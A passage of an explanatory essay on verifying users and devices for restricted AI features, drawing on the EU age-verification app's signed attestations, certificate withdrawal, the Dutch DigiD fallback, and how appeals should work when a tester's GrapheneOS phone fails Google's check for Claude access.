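An app's maker signs a statement that a copy of the app is genuine, and the statement expires within 24 hours. Before supplying any proofs, an issuer checks the signature against the maker's certificate on the Commission's list. If someone steals the maker's signing key, the Commission can withdraw the certificate, and every issuer will then refuse that app. A mistaken withdrawal would stop honest users from getting new proofs through the app, though proofs already on their phones could last up to three months. The EU Age Verification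 Solution expects its planned scheme to include dispute resolution, but the rules are unfinished.

An independent body could assess operating systems and issuers of professional credentials, then publish a list of those it recommends AI providers accept, with its reasons. Each provider could depart from the recommendations, so a mistake by the body would not automatically exclude a tester everywhere. Providers would also not each have to assess GrapheneOS themselves.

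Offering another way to get access may matter more than improving any single check. The Netherlands will keep DigiD, its existing login system, alongside the new wallet, and organisations that must accept DigiD will still have to do so. For a restricted AI feature, the alternative could be a physical security key and a live interview. The EU's age app accepts some risk from older phones because its designers thought excluding people was worse and a false proof of age was relatively harmless. A provider of AI help with software exploits could not accept that risk so easily, but it could review its few exceptions by hand.

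An appeal also has to go to somebody who can change the result. If the tester's GrapheneOS phone fails Google's check, Anthropic's support staff cannot change the label, and Google has no reason to consider whether the tester deserves access to Claude. The provider chose to rely on the label, so it should hear the appeal and be able to accept other evidence. It should also say which check failed, because a tester who sees only "verification failed" may spend weeks collecting unnecessary references when borrowing another phone would have solved the problem that afternoon.
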